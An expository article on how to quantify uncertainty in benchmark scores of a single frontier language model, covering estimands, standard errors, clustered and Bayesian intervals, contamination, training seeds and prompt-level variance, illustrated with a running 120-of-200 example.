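# Uncertainty in the evaluation of a single frontier model whose test conditions cannot be freely varied

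## What goes into a score, and what can be varied

To evaluate a language model, an evaluator gives it a set of tasks, marks its answers and reports the average mark as a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and governments, customers and safety researchers rely on them to judge what the model can do.

A score depends on the model, the tasks, and the evaluation conditions, which are anything else that can change the score. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, how much text the model may produce, and who or what marks the answers. Evaluators usually run one or a few of the possible combinations, and the developer trained the model once, so nobody sees what the score would have been under most other arrangements. How far to trust a single score is therefore partly a question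 of statistics and partly a question of access.

The following discussion uses one invented example throughout. A model attempts 200 tasks, once each, with one prompt and one scaffold. A scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that gives a model tools, keeps its state and turns its outputs into actions. The model solves 120 tasks, so its score is 60%.

### From task to score

Written guidance on running an evaluation is recent. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide for comment. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. In July, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published a step-by-step guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI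 Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The evaluator first chooses tasks, often by adopting a public benchmark. Scores on the same benchmark can still cover different tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, OpenAI scored its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble.

The prompt can vary even for a simple benchmark. Epoch AI found four different prompt templates in four code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four options each. One template ends by asking the model to think step by step, another asks for this and for a last line in a fixed format, and the other two don't ask the model to reason. The libraries also differ in the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the question, and in their default temperature, which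 ranges from 0 to 1.

A model can answer the same question differently each time it is run. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a generative model as a learned probability distribution from which each run draws an output. Temperature controls how widely these draws vary. The International Network warns that outputs still vary at a temperature of zero, which should remove chance, for instance because of how the provider's machines process requests in batches. The evaluator also decides how long the model may work, through a token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and often a reasoning-effort setting.

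Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Average scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied over a similar range, so the experiment is not good evidence that prompt or temperature affected the score. It can't rule out a small effect either, because 198 questions are too few to distinguish one from noise.

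Tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program, also need a scaffold and an environment for the model to work in, for example a virtual machine that holds the program. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, and changing it can move a score by ten points or more. A faulty environment can make a task impossible or leave the solution where the model can find it.

How requests reach the model also affects its score. When Epoch AI ran the same open-weight models through different hosting companies and kept everything else constant, scores differed for every model it tested. Some hosts rejected requests at busy moments or cut answers short. One did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so all three levels of effort performed alike. Counting failed requests as wrong answers, which Epoch AI does not normally do for the scores it publishes, inflated some of the gaps. Still,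 MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gap of 23 percentage points on a simulated customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support.

The evaluator then grades the model's answers. For multiple-choice questions, a few lines of code can extract the chosen letter, and for programming tasks, a test suite runs the model's code. A second model, called a judge, often grades open-ended answers. Judges make mistakes, so the International Network advises evaluators to compare the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample.

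Last, the evaluator chooses how to combine the marks into one number. If the model solves a task on half of its attempts, averaging over attempts gives that task a score of 0.5. Under "pass@4", where one success in four attempts is enough, the same task has a 15 in 16 chance of counting as solved, assuming independent attempts. Both numbers are legitimate, but they measure different things. The running example has only one attempt per task, so the evaluator does not face this choice, but also cannot tell how often a second attempt would have had a different result.

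### Why a frontier model exists only once

The direct way to find out how much of the 60% came down to luck in training would be to train the model again with a different random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, and repeat the evaluation. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) call everything controllable about training, including the architecture, the data and the seeds, the training recipe. They observe that developers can train a model only once at the largest scale.

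Training a frontier model a second time just to put an error bar on a benchmark score would cost too much. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, which it still listed in July 2026 as the largest known training run. The estimate multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The number of hours is the less certain figure, because it rests largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague, but even half the estimated cost would rule out a second run for this purpose.

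Developers train many models related to the one they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs for released models accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. They estimate the final-run share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, with wide error bars. So a developer may well know something about how changing the data or seed affects scores, at least in smaller models, but an outside reader of the published score usually does not.

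Outsiders also cannot reconstruct how the model was trained. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers released 80 without the training code. Several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations. The most common form of release, used for 45 models, was an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Dobriban calls this kind of access black-box, because the user sees only the inputs and outputs. Some providers also return the probability of each output, which makes the access gray-box. Open weights let outsiders look inside the model, but even then, as König and colleagues point out, the data mixture (the sources of the training data and their proportions) is commonly missing.

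Evaluators also have little time to vary conditions. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI alone with 19 notable models in 2025, about one every 19 days, so an evaluator who spends two months on this may finish after a successor has appeared. The first weeks after release, when evaluators most want results, are also a poor time to measure. Epoch AI compared hosting companies and found that they served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one.

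Old versions also become unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. In October 2025 Anthropic listed the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as deprecated on August 13 and due for retirement on October 29, which gave users eleven weeks' notice. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed on June 15, 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation company Make to customers whose software depended on those models.

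### Who can change which condition

The conditions fall into groups according to who could still change them once a score is out.

| Who can change it | Conditions | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator | Prompt, scaffold, token budget, sampling settings, number of attempts, judge | The price of more runs and more grading, and staff time |
| Only the developer | Access to internal states (the numbers inside the network as it works) and to checkpoints (copies saved during training); for closed models, usually the serving software and safeguards too | Permission |
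| Nobody after the fact | Data mixture, random seed, architecture; every run-time condition of a model that has vanished | The training run is over, or the model is gone |

The data mixture is in the last row because changing it produces another model, whereas changing the prompt tests the same model under a new condition. A developer with enough money could train again on different data, and the new model's score would help show how much the training recipe matters. It would not show what the first model would have scored under a different prompt.

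The row a factor belongs in can change. Open weights give anyone with suitable hardware access to a model's internal states. A retirement date moves prompts and scaffolds towards the bottom row, because evaluators can vary them only while the model is available.

Whether a model can be rerun is therefore a matter of degree. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 but still offers it on its API by request, though it has not promised to do the same for every later model. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude models, sets its own retirement schedule, so a model retired on one platform can remain available on another. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider and all settings. With these records, someone can apply a new judge to the old answers years after the model is gone,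 but cannot try a new prompt.

A model that is still sold can also be hard to rerun faithfully if the provider has changed how it serves the model under the same name.

In the strict case, the reader has only a published score, such as "120 of 200". They cannot query the model or regrade saved answers, and they may not know which 120 tasks the model solved. Any conclusions they draw about other prompts or scaffolds must rest on assumptions or on evidence about other models.

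### The error bar on 120 of 200

The International Network asks evaluators to report results with a standard error, a confidence interval or a credible interval. All three can be calculated even in the strict case, because they require only the two published numbers. The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results.

Think of the 200 tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Another draw would have contained a few more easy tasks, or a few more hard ones, and the score might have come out at 57% or 64%. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For a share *p* of *n* independent tasks it is

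√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score gives the usual 95% confidence interval, here from about 53 to 67. The 95% describes the procedure: if evaluators drew fresh sets of 200 tasks again and again and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the solve rate for the whole pool. It is tempting to read it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 53 and 67, but the calculation does not license that.

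The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. This matters when evaluators tune their set-up, because tuning leaves fewer tasks for the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests holding back 20 to 30% of the tasks for that score, so that nobody adjusts the prompt to the questions used to calculate it. Out of 200 tasks, that leaves 40 to 60, and a score of 60% would have a standard error between 6 and 8 points.

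A Bayesian analysis does give a probability for the true solve rate, but it requires a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the result. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, her updated distribution. A range that holds 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. With a flat prior, which treats every solve rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 120 successes in 200 give a credible interval of about 53% to 67%. This matches the confidence interval to the nearest percentage point, but only the credible interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior.

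A less neutral prior gives a different answer. An analyst who has followed earlier models might have a prior that carries as much weight as 100 tasks with 50 solved. Her posterior would centre on 170 out of 300, or 57%, with an interval from about 51% to 62%. More data would shrink the disagreement. With 600 tasks solved out of 1,000, her estimate would be 59%, compared with 60% for the analyst with the flat prior. More tasks would not help with an unknown on which the data have no bearing, such as the effect of a prompt that nobody tried, because the posterior would still equal the prior.

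## What the score is meant to estimate

The interval from 53% to 67% describes how the score might change with a fresh set of similar tasks. A company that plans to run the model in its own software may want to know how the score would change with a different scaffold, and a researcher who studies how the developer trains models may want to know how it would change with another training run. These readers can all start from the same 120 successes, but they need different error bars because they want to estimate different quantities.

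Statisticians call the exact quantity being estimated the estimand. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) borrows the idea from international guidelines for clinical trials. It asks evaluators to specify the metric, the population it covers, how to collect and handle the data, and how to combine the results. In the running example, the metric is whether the model solves a task, and the combined result is a simple mean. Handling the data includes deciding whether a failed request counts as a wrong answer. The population is harder to specify. A reader can't tell from "120 of 200" whether the claim extends beyond these tasks, this prompt or this copy of the model.

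### Three estimands

Let *m* denote the trained model and *c* a configuration, which is one complete set of evaluation conditions. The model's true score in that configuration, *S*(*m*, *c*), is its probability of solving each task, averaged over the tasks. The evaluator used one configuration, *c*₀, and observed a score of 60%.

Estimand A is the score of this model in this exact configuration:

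A = *S*(*m*, *c*₀).

An ordinary evaluation estimates A directly. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recommends claiming more only if the design supports it, for instance by testing each model with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that people use "agent performance" both for models compared under a common set-up and for complete agents compared with each other.

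Estimand B is the score of this model averaged over a stated population of prompts and scaffolds:

B = E[*S*(*m*, *c*)], with *c* drawn from *Q*.

Here E stands for an average, and *Q* is the probability distribution that weights each configuration, so B is undefined until someone specifies *Q*. Suppose there are only two scaffolds, and the model would score 60% with one and 50% with the other. If *Q* weights them equally, B is 55%. If nine in ten users have the better scaffold and *Q* reflects this, B is 59%.

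In practice, *Q* is often loosely defined. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates a "universe score", the part of a model's performance that should persist across new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds resembling those on a leaderboard. Readers could disagree about which ones are similar enough to count, and this can matter a good deal. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) examined how reliably a single judge can separate AI systems on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Reliability would be 1 if all the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between systems. With unlimited questions, a single judge could reach at most 0.600 when the population was nine judges, and 0.798 when Anand kept only the six current ones. The judges left out included one he had originally chosen because it was weak.

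The observed 60% is a fair estimate of B only if the evaluator's prompt and scaffold are typical of *Q*. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on practice tasks and keeps the best will probably overestimate B, even if the score is about right for A. (Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want something else again, the highest score that any configuration would reach.)

Estimand C is the score expected from the training recipe if the developer ran it again:

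C = E[*S*(*M*, *c*₀)], with *M* drawn from the models that recipe *ψ* could produce.

König and colleagues also write about the expected outcome of a recipe, but they count the random seeds as part of the recipe, so only the variation that nobody can control remains. For C, the seeds have to vary, as Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) allow in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained BERT, a small early language model, 25 times, with different starting weights and a different order of training examples each time. They distinguish the artifact, one trained copy, from the procedure that produced it, and summarise the procedure by its average score over seeds. With a single copy, an evaluator has one draw from the distribution of scores and no information about its width.

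Researchers confused A with C long before frontier models existed. Cross-validation is a standard way to estimate a model's error by repeatedly training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand, which is what one would like to know.

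The table shows how each condition enters the three estimands.

| Condition | A: this configuration | B: stated population | C: training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, scaffold, token budget, grader | Part of the target | Nuisance: the target is an average over *Q* | Part of the target |
| Random seed of the training run | Neither: its effect is already in the weights | Neither | Nuisance |
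| Data mixture, architecture, training settings | Neither: their effect is already in the weights | Neither | Part of the target |
| Chance in the model's answers | Nuisance | Nuisance | Nuisance |

The tasks are missing from the table because the evaluator has a separate choice to make about them under every estimand.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, is about this choice. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. In the running example, benchmark accuracy is the model's average chance of success over the 200 tasks, and generalized accuracy is its average chance over the pool that the tasks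 represent. Neither definition mentions other prompts or scaffolds, so both are versions of estimand A.

The report compares several ways of estimating the two. One takes the simple average and uses the standard error formula that gave the interval from 53% to 67%. Another, which NIST calls regression-free, also averages the marks but uses several trials per question to separate a question's difficulty from the model's inconsistency.

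The report's main proposal is a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, which other fields have used for a long time. For right-or-wrong answers, its usual form is

log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) = *a* − *dᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the chance that the language model solves question *i*, *a* is its ability and *dᵢ* is the difficulty of the question. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The GLMM is "mixed" because it treats ability as a fixed number to estimate and the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, typically a normal one. After fitting it, the analyst gets generalized accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties, including those of questions that nobody has written.

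Keller and colleagues applied these methods to 22 frontier models, all accessed through APIs, on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual exam questions). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracies for each model but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave unnecessarily wide intervals, much wider than those from the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the intervals from the simple average were valid but the widest, those from the regression-free method were narrower, and those from the GLMM were the narrowest.

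Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they also account for the selection of questions, so some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For these pairs, an evaluator could confidently say that one model was better on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it was better at questions of that kind.

The extra precision of the GLMM depends on its assumptions. NIST claims the advantage only for a well-specified GLMM, and if the real difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the interval may be too narrow. The GLMM provides some ways to check this. Its difficulty estimates also showed that the question writers' judgments of difficulty had little to do with how hard the questions were for the language models.

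The same fit splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on a single question. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question, but their performance varied more across the penguin questions. Repeating the evaluation on the same questions would therefore change the Formal Fallacies score more, while switching to new questions would change the penguin score more.

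### Two evaluators, one set of results

The difference can be large. Suppose the model in the running example attempts each of the 200 tasks four times, always with the same prompt and scaffold. It solves 100 tasks on every attempt, 40 on exactly two attempts, and 60 on none. That makes 480 successes in 800 attempts, or 60% again. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, receive these results.

Ana reports scores on this benchmark for a group that tests every new model on the same 200 tasks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed set of problems as the target for this purpose, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. Ben wants to know how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind, so for him the 200 tasks are a sample.

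Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula that covers both cases. With *N* tasks and *R* attempts at each, the variance of the score is

(*σ*² + *w*/*R*)/*N*,

where *σ*² is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks and *w* is the average variance of a single attempt at a task. Ana drops *σ*², because her tasks will not change. Only the 40 unstable tasks contribute to *w*, which comes to about 0.067. Her standard error is √(0.067/800), or 0.9 points, and her 95% interval runs from 58% to 62%. Ben keeps both terms. His standard error is 3.1 points, and his interval runs from 54% to 66%.

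Both intervals are right. Ana could make hers as narrow as she liked with more attempts at the same tasks. Even unlimited attempts would only shrink Ben's margin from 6.1 points to 5.8, so he needs more tasks to narrow it much.

A third evaluator might treat the 800 attempts as independent tasks and report 57% to 63%, which is too wide for Ana and too narrow for Ben. Zhou and colleagues found this error in real data. They ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each problem. Pooling the runs in this way gave an interval that was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed benchmark. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, which matches the proportion of stable tasks in the thought experiment. They note that Ben's reading is an idealisation for their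 own benchmark, because they took the most recent problems rather than a random sample from a defined population.

In the original running example, with one attempt per task, Ben can still calculate an interval but Ana can't, because a result of 120 out of 200 doesn't show how much her score would vary between repeats. The model might always solve the same 120 tasks and never the other 80, in which case every repeat would give exactly 60% and the benchmark score would have no sampling error. Or it might have a 60% chance on every task, and repeats would differ by several points. According to Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs per task are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source.

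### Whether the data mixture counts as uncertainty

Outsiders rarely know what a frontier model was trained on, and it is natural to think that this ignorance should widen the error bar. The opposite view is that the data mixture is no source of uncertainty about a deployed model, because that model is fixed. The argument has four premises:

1. The claim is about one trained model, whose weights no longer change.
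2. The training data affect the model's answers only through its weights. Its true score is therefore a fixed number, whatever mixture produced the weights.
3. The evaluator tests those weights by running them, and the results bear on the true score in the same way whatever the mixture was.
4. An unknown adds no uncertainty about a quantity if it changes neither the quantity nor the way the results bear on it.

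So not knowing the data mixture adds no uncertainty about the model's score. You can weigh a loaf without the recipe.

Some evaluators already calculate error bars in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares language models with probes, small classifiers that detect something from a model's internal states. The error bars for the language models cover only the noise from a finite test set, while those for the probes cover the choice of seed, because the researchers trained probes with 100 seeds and kept the best. This fits what the researchers could vary, since they could easily have trained another hundred probes but had to take the language models as given.

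*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) appears to take the contrary position that every comparison between models whose training involves chance "rests on repeated runs". That is true for C, where the comparison is between training procedures. But someone choosing between two finished models, both of which they can test, does not need to know how retrained versions of them would have scored.

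A Bayesian might object to premise 4. If she learned that the developer had trained heavily on programming, she would expect a higher score on programming tasks before seeing any results, and her posterior would change a little. So the training mixture can be useful evidence even about a fixed model. But leaving this evidence out only makes the interval less precise, and the effect shrinks with more tasks, as it does for any difference in priors.

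The argument is weaker when tasks are contaminated. Suppose that 40 of the 200 tasks were in the training data and the model solved 38 of them from memory. That leaves 82 solved out of the other 160, or 51%. Ana's estimate does not change, because the model does solve 60% of the tasks in her benchmark. Ben's should fall to 51%, with an interval from about 44% to 59%. The interval he would have calculated from all 200 tasks, 53% to 67%, does not contain his new estimate. Premise 3 fails here because, although the model's accuracy on new tasks is still a fixed number, what the results imply about it depends on what was in the training data. That makes the mixture a nuisance parameter for Ben in the strict sense, an unknown that affects the data but is not what he wants to know.

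Tasks that the developer has never had access to would help, but more tasks from the same public source would not, since the model may have seen those too. PYMNTS, in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, reports that NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 with datasets that it keeps from developers for this reason. Secret tasks don't solve a milder problem, though. König and colleagues cite a range of evidence that the data mixtures of newer models increasingly reflect benchmark tasks, which can happen without copying any of them. A model trained this way may do just as well on secret tasks in the same style. Its generalized accuracy is high, but that doesn't show that it is equally good at less similar work.

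Premise 1 fails when a reader applies the result to the developer's next model and assumes that it will also solve about 60% of such tasks. The successor has different weights and usually a different recipe, so even C, which describes repeats of the old recipe, doesn't cover its score. König and colleagues cite studies in which conclusions about the best training data reversed when other training settings changed. A reader who doesn't know what the developer changed has to count the data mixture among the sources of uncertainty, at least until they can test the successor. Zhou and colleagues similarly restrict their results to the systems they accessed, rather than "a provider's model family".

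A claim about the developer's method also falls outside premise 1. Suppose the developer says that a new way of filtering training data raised the score from 55% to 60%. This is a claim about the difference between two values of C. Testing both models on enough tasks could show that the new one is better, but not that the filter was the reason, because the two training runs also differed by chance.

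Chance variation in training can be larger than the effect a developer wants to demonstrate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. Two runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%, a wider gap than any change to data or recipe produced in the study. The largest of those effects was 6.3 points, and the researchers estimate that confirming it would take about 11 runs of each recipe. Three runs of one fine-tuning recipe are weak evidence about the size of the spread elsewhere, and the researchers expect only their warning about single runs to carry over.

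An evaluation can report both kinds of uncertainty. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives two intervals for the same comparisons. One comes from resampling the test items and treats the trained models as fixed, and the other comes from the scores of three training seeds and treats the test set as fixed. The seed interval is rough because, with three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one.

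The data mixture is part of the target as long as the developer's claim about filtering concerns only this filter on this data. If the developer also claims that the filter would help other developers, the mixture becomes a nuisance parameter, and repeated runs on the original data can't show how much the mixture affects the result.

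## What ordinary error bars leave out

The error bar on a published score usually describes how the score might change on new tasks of the same kind, with the same prompt and scaffold. A careless calculation can make the error bar too narrow even for that. Statisticians have good corrections for the common mistakes, but none of them widens the interval to account for untested prompts.

### Related tasks and repeated attempts

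The standard error of 3.5 points relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed, however the individual draws are distributed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the theorem to evaluations and, like Ben, treats the questions as a sample. The evaluator calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the marks by the square root of the number of questions. This also works for partial credit, and for right-or-wrong marks it reduces to the formula used so far.

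The draws are not independent when tasks are related. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. With *k* clusters, the standard error is

√(*D*₁² + *D*₂² + … + *D*ₖ²)/*n*,

where each *D* belongs to one cluster and is the sum, over its tasks, of the mark minus the overall average. If marks within a cluster rise and fall together, these differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into many languages, it went from 0.86 to 1.62, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

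Suppose the 200 tasks in the running example came from 20 code repositories, ten from each, and the results of two tasks from the same repository had a correlation of 0.2. By a standard result from survey sampling, the variance would be larger by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The standard error would rise from 3.5 to 5.8 points, and the 200 tasks would give only as much precision as about 71 independent ones.

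The evaluator has to know which tasks are related. For benchmarks that don't label related tasks, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, proposes using a statistical model to look for groups in the text of the tasks. ("Prompt" in the title means a test item.) On tests of resistance to adversarial inputs, this method reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

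Several attempts at the same task also form a cluster, so Ben's interval was too narrow when he pooled the 800 attempts. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, making two attempts at each task instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and making four reduces it by half.

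He warns against lowering the temperature to get the same benefit. On a true-or-false test of this kind, a temperature of zero would turn every success probability above one half into 1 and the rest into 0. Attempts at the same task would no longer vary, but the variance between tasks would triple, and further attempts could not reduce it.

Attempts may also vary more than these calculations assume. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* examines repeated evaluations on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. A statistical model with an extra parameter for excess variation fitted the results much better than one without it. Standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed.

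### Too few tasks

Ordinary error bars rely on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples, but some benchmarks are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions AIME, with 15 problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's success rate.

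To test the formula in less extreme cases, they drew 100 true solve rates at random, simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four benchmark sizes, and measured the interval's coverage, which is the proportion of simulations in which it contained the true rate. The 95% interval's coverage was 92.5% with 100 tasks and lower with fewer. The ordinary bootstrap also performed poorly. It repeatedly draws tasks from the results at random, with replacement, recalculates the score each time, and takes the middle 95% of those scores as the interval.

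Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and the Bayesian credible interval with a flat prior. The Wilson interval contains every solve rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that solve rate instead of from the score. For the credible interval, the posterior after *s* successes in *n* tasks is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*, and standard software gives its quantiles. For 20 out of 20, both intervals run from about 84% to 100%. For 120 out of 200, the Wilson interval agrees to the nearest percentage point with the two intervals already calculated, so the running example doesn't need a replacement.

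Error bars are harder to get right on small benchmarks with related tasks. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered formula produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own solve rate had the right coverage at every size. But they had generated the data from that same model, which nearly guarantees the result. The better argument for the Bayesian intervals is that they generally still did no worse than the usual ones when the true solve rates were generated differently.

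### Four methods compared

Evaluation data often have several levels. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes them as repeated attempts within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains, often with several models attempting the same questions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty from such data:

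- a naive interval, which ignores the levels
- a bootstrap that resamples individual items
- a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results
- a hierarchical Bayesian generalized linear model, a relative of NIST's GLMM that uses results from all the groups to improve the estimate for each one

The comparison had three parts, two with question-answering benchmarks and one with an agentic benchmark. The agentic part also tested the methods on small amounts of data. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates of performance, which could make differences between models look significant when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian model was less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agentic one. Its estimate of how much reasoning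 helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. The lower bias matters more than the stability, which alone would be weak evidence for the Bayesian model because a strong prior also keeps estimates steady.

A bootstrap can also resample at more than one level. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the cluster bootstrap, which keeps all the results in each group it draws, from the hierarchical bootstrap, which draws again within each group and is more conservative. For agents that operate a computer, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the hierarchical version, which resamples scenarios, then environment configurations, then individual runs. Resampling only the runs "dramatically" understates the uncertainty. If the evaluator used only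 one configuration, however, resampling configurations has no effect.

All of these methods have the same limit. They estimate uncertainty from variation in the results, so they can't measure the uncertainty due to a condition that never varied. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that packages many of the standard corrections. Its input table has columns for the task, model and score, and optional columns for the benchmark subset and attempt number, but no column for the prompt.

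### The error that does not shrink

How much the missing prompts matter depends on the estimand. Take estimand B, the model's score averaged over a stated population of prompts, and keep the scaffold fixed for simplicity. Suppose the evaluator's prompt is a random draw from that population. The mark on task *i* is then

*sᵢ* = B + *b* + *tᵢ*,

where *b* is how much this prompt raises or lowers the score overall, and *tᵢ* is everything particular to the task: its difficulty, chance in the answer, and any peculiar reaction to this prompt. Averaging over *n* independent tasks shrinks the contribution of *tᵢ*. It leaves *b* untouched, because *b* is the same in every mark. The variance of the score around B is therefore

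*σ*²(task)/*n* + *σ*²(prompt).

The two variances in this formula, one between tasks and one between prompts, are called variance components. The usual standard error includes only the between-task term.

In the running example, the task variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is √(0.24/200 + 0.04²), or 5.3 points instead of 3.5. The interval for B is then 50% to 70%.

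The discrepancy grows as the number of tasks increases. The table assumes that prompt effects are normally distributed. Coverage here means the share of evaluations, each with a new prompt and new tasks, in which the usual interval would contain B.

| Tasks | Usual interval | Correct interval for B | Coverage of B by the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.8 points | ±10.4 points | 80% |
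| 2,000 | ±2.1 points | ±8.1 points | 40% |
| 20,000 | ±0.7 points | ±7.9 points | 13% |

With ten times as many tasks, the evaluator's reported interval becomes less than a third as wide, but more likely to miss B than to contain it. The correct interval never gets narrower than ±7.8 points, however many tasks are added. The simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) show the same decline in coverage as the number of items grows. For Ben, who asks about one prompt, the usual interval still has 95% coverage.

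Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a similar failure in real results, with templates for maths problems in place of prompts. He scored a small open model on sets of 100 problems. When each problem in a set came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, it rose to 9.2 points. The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

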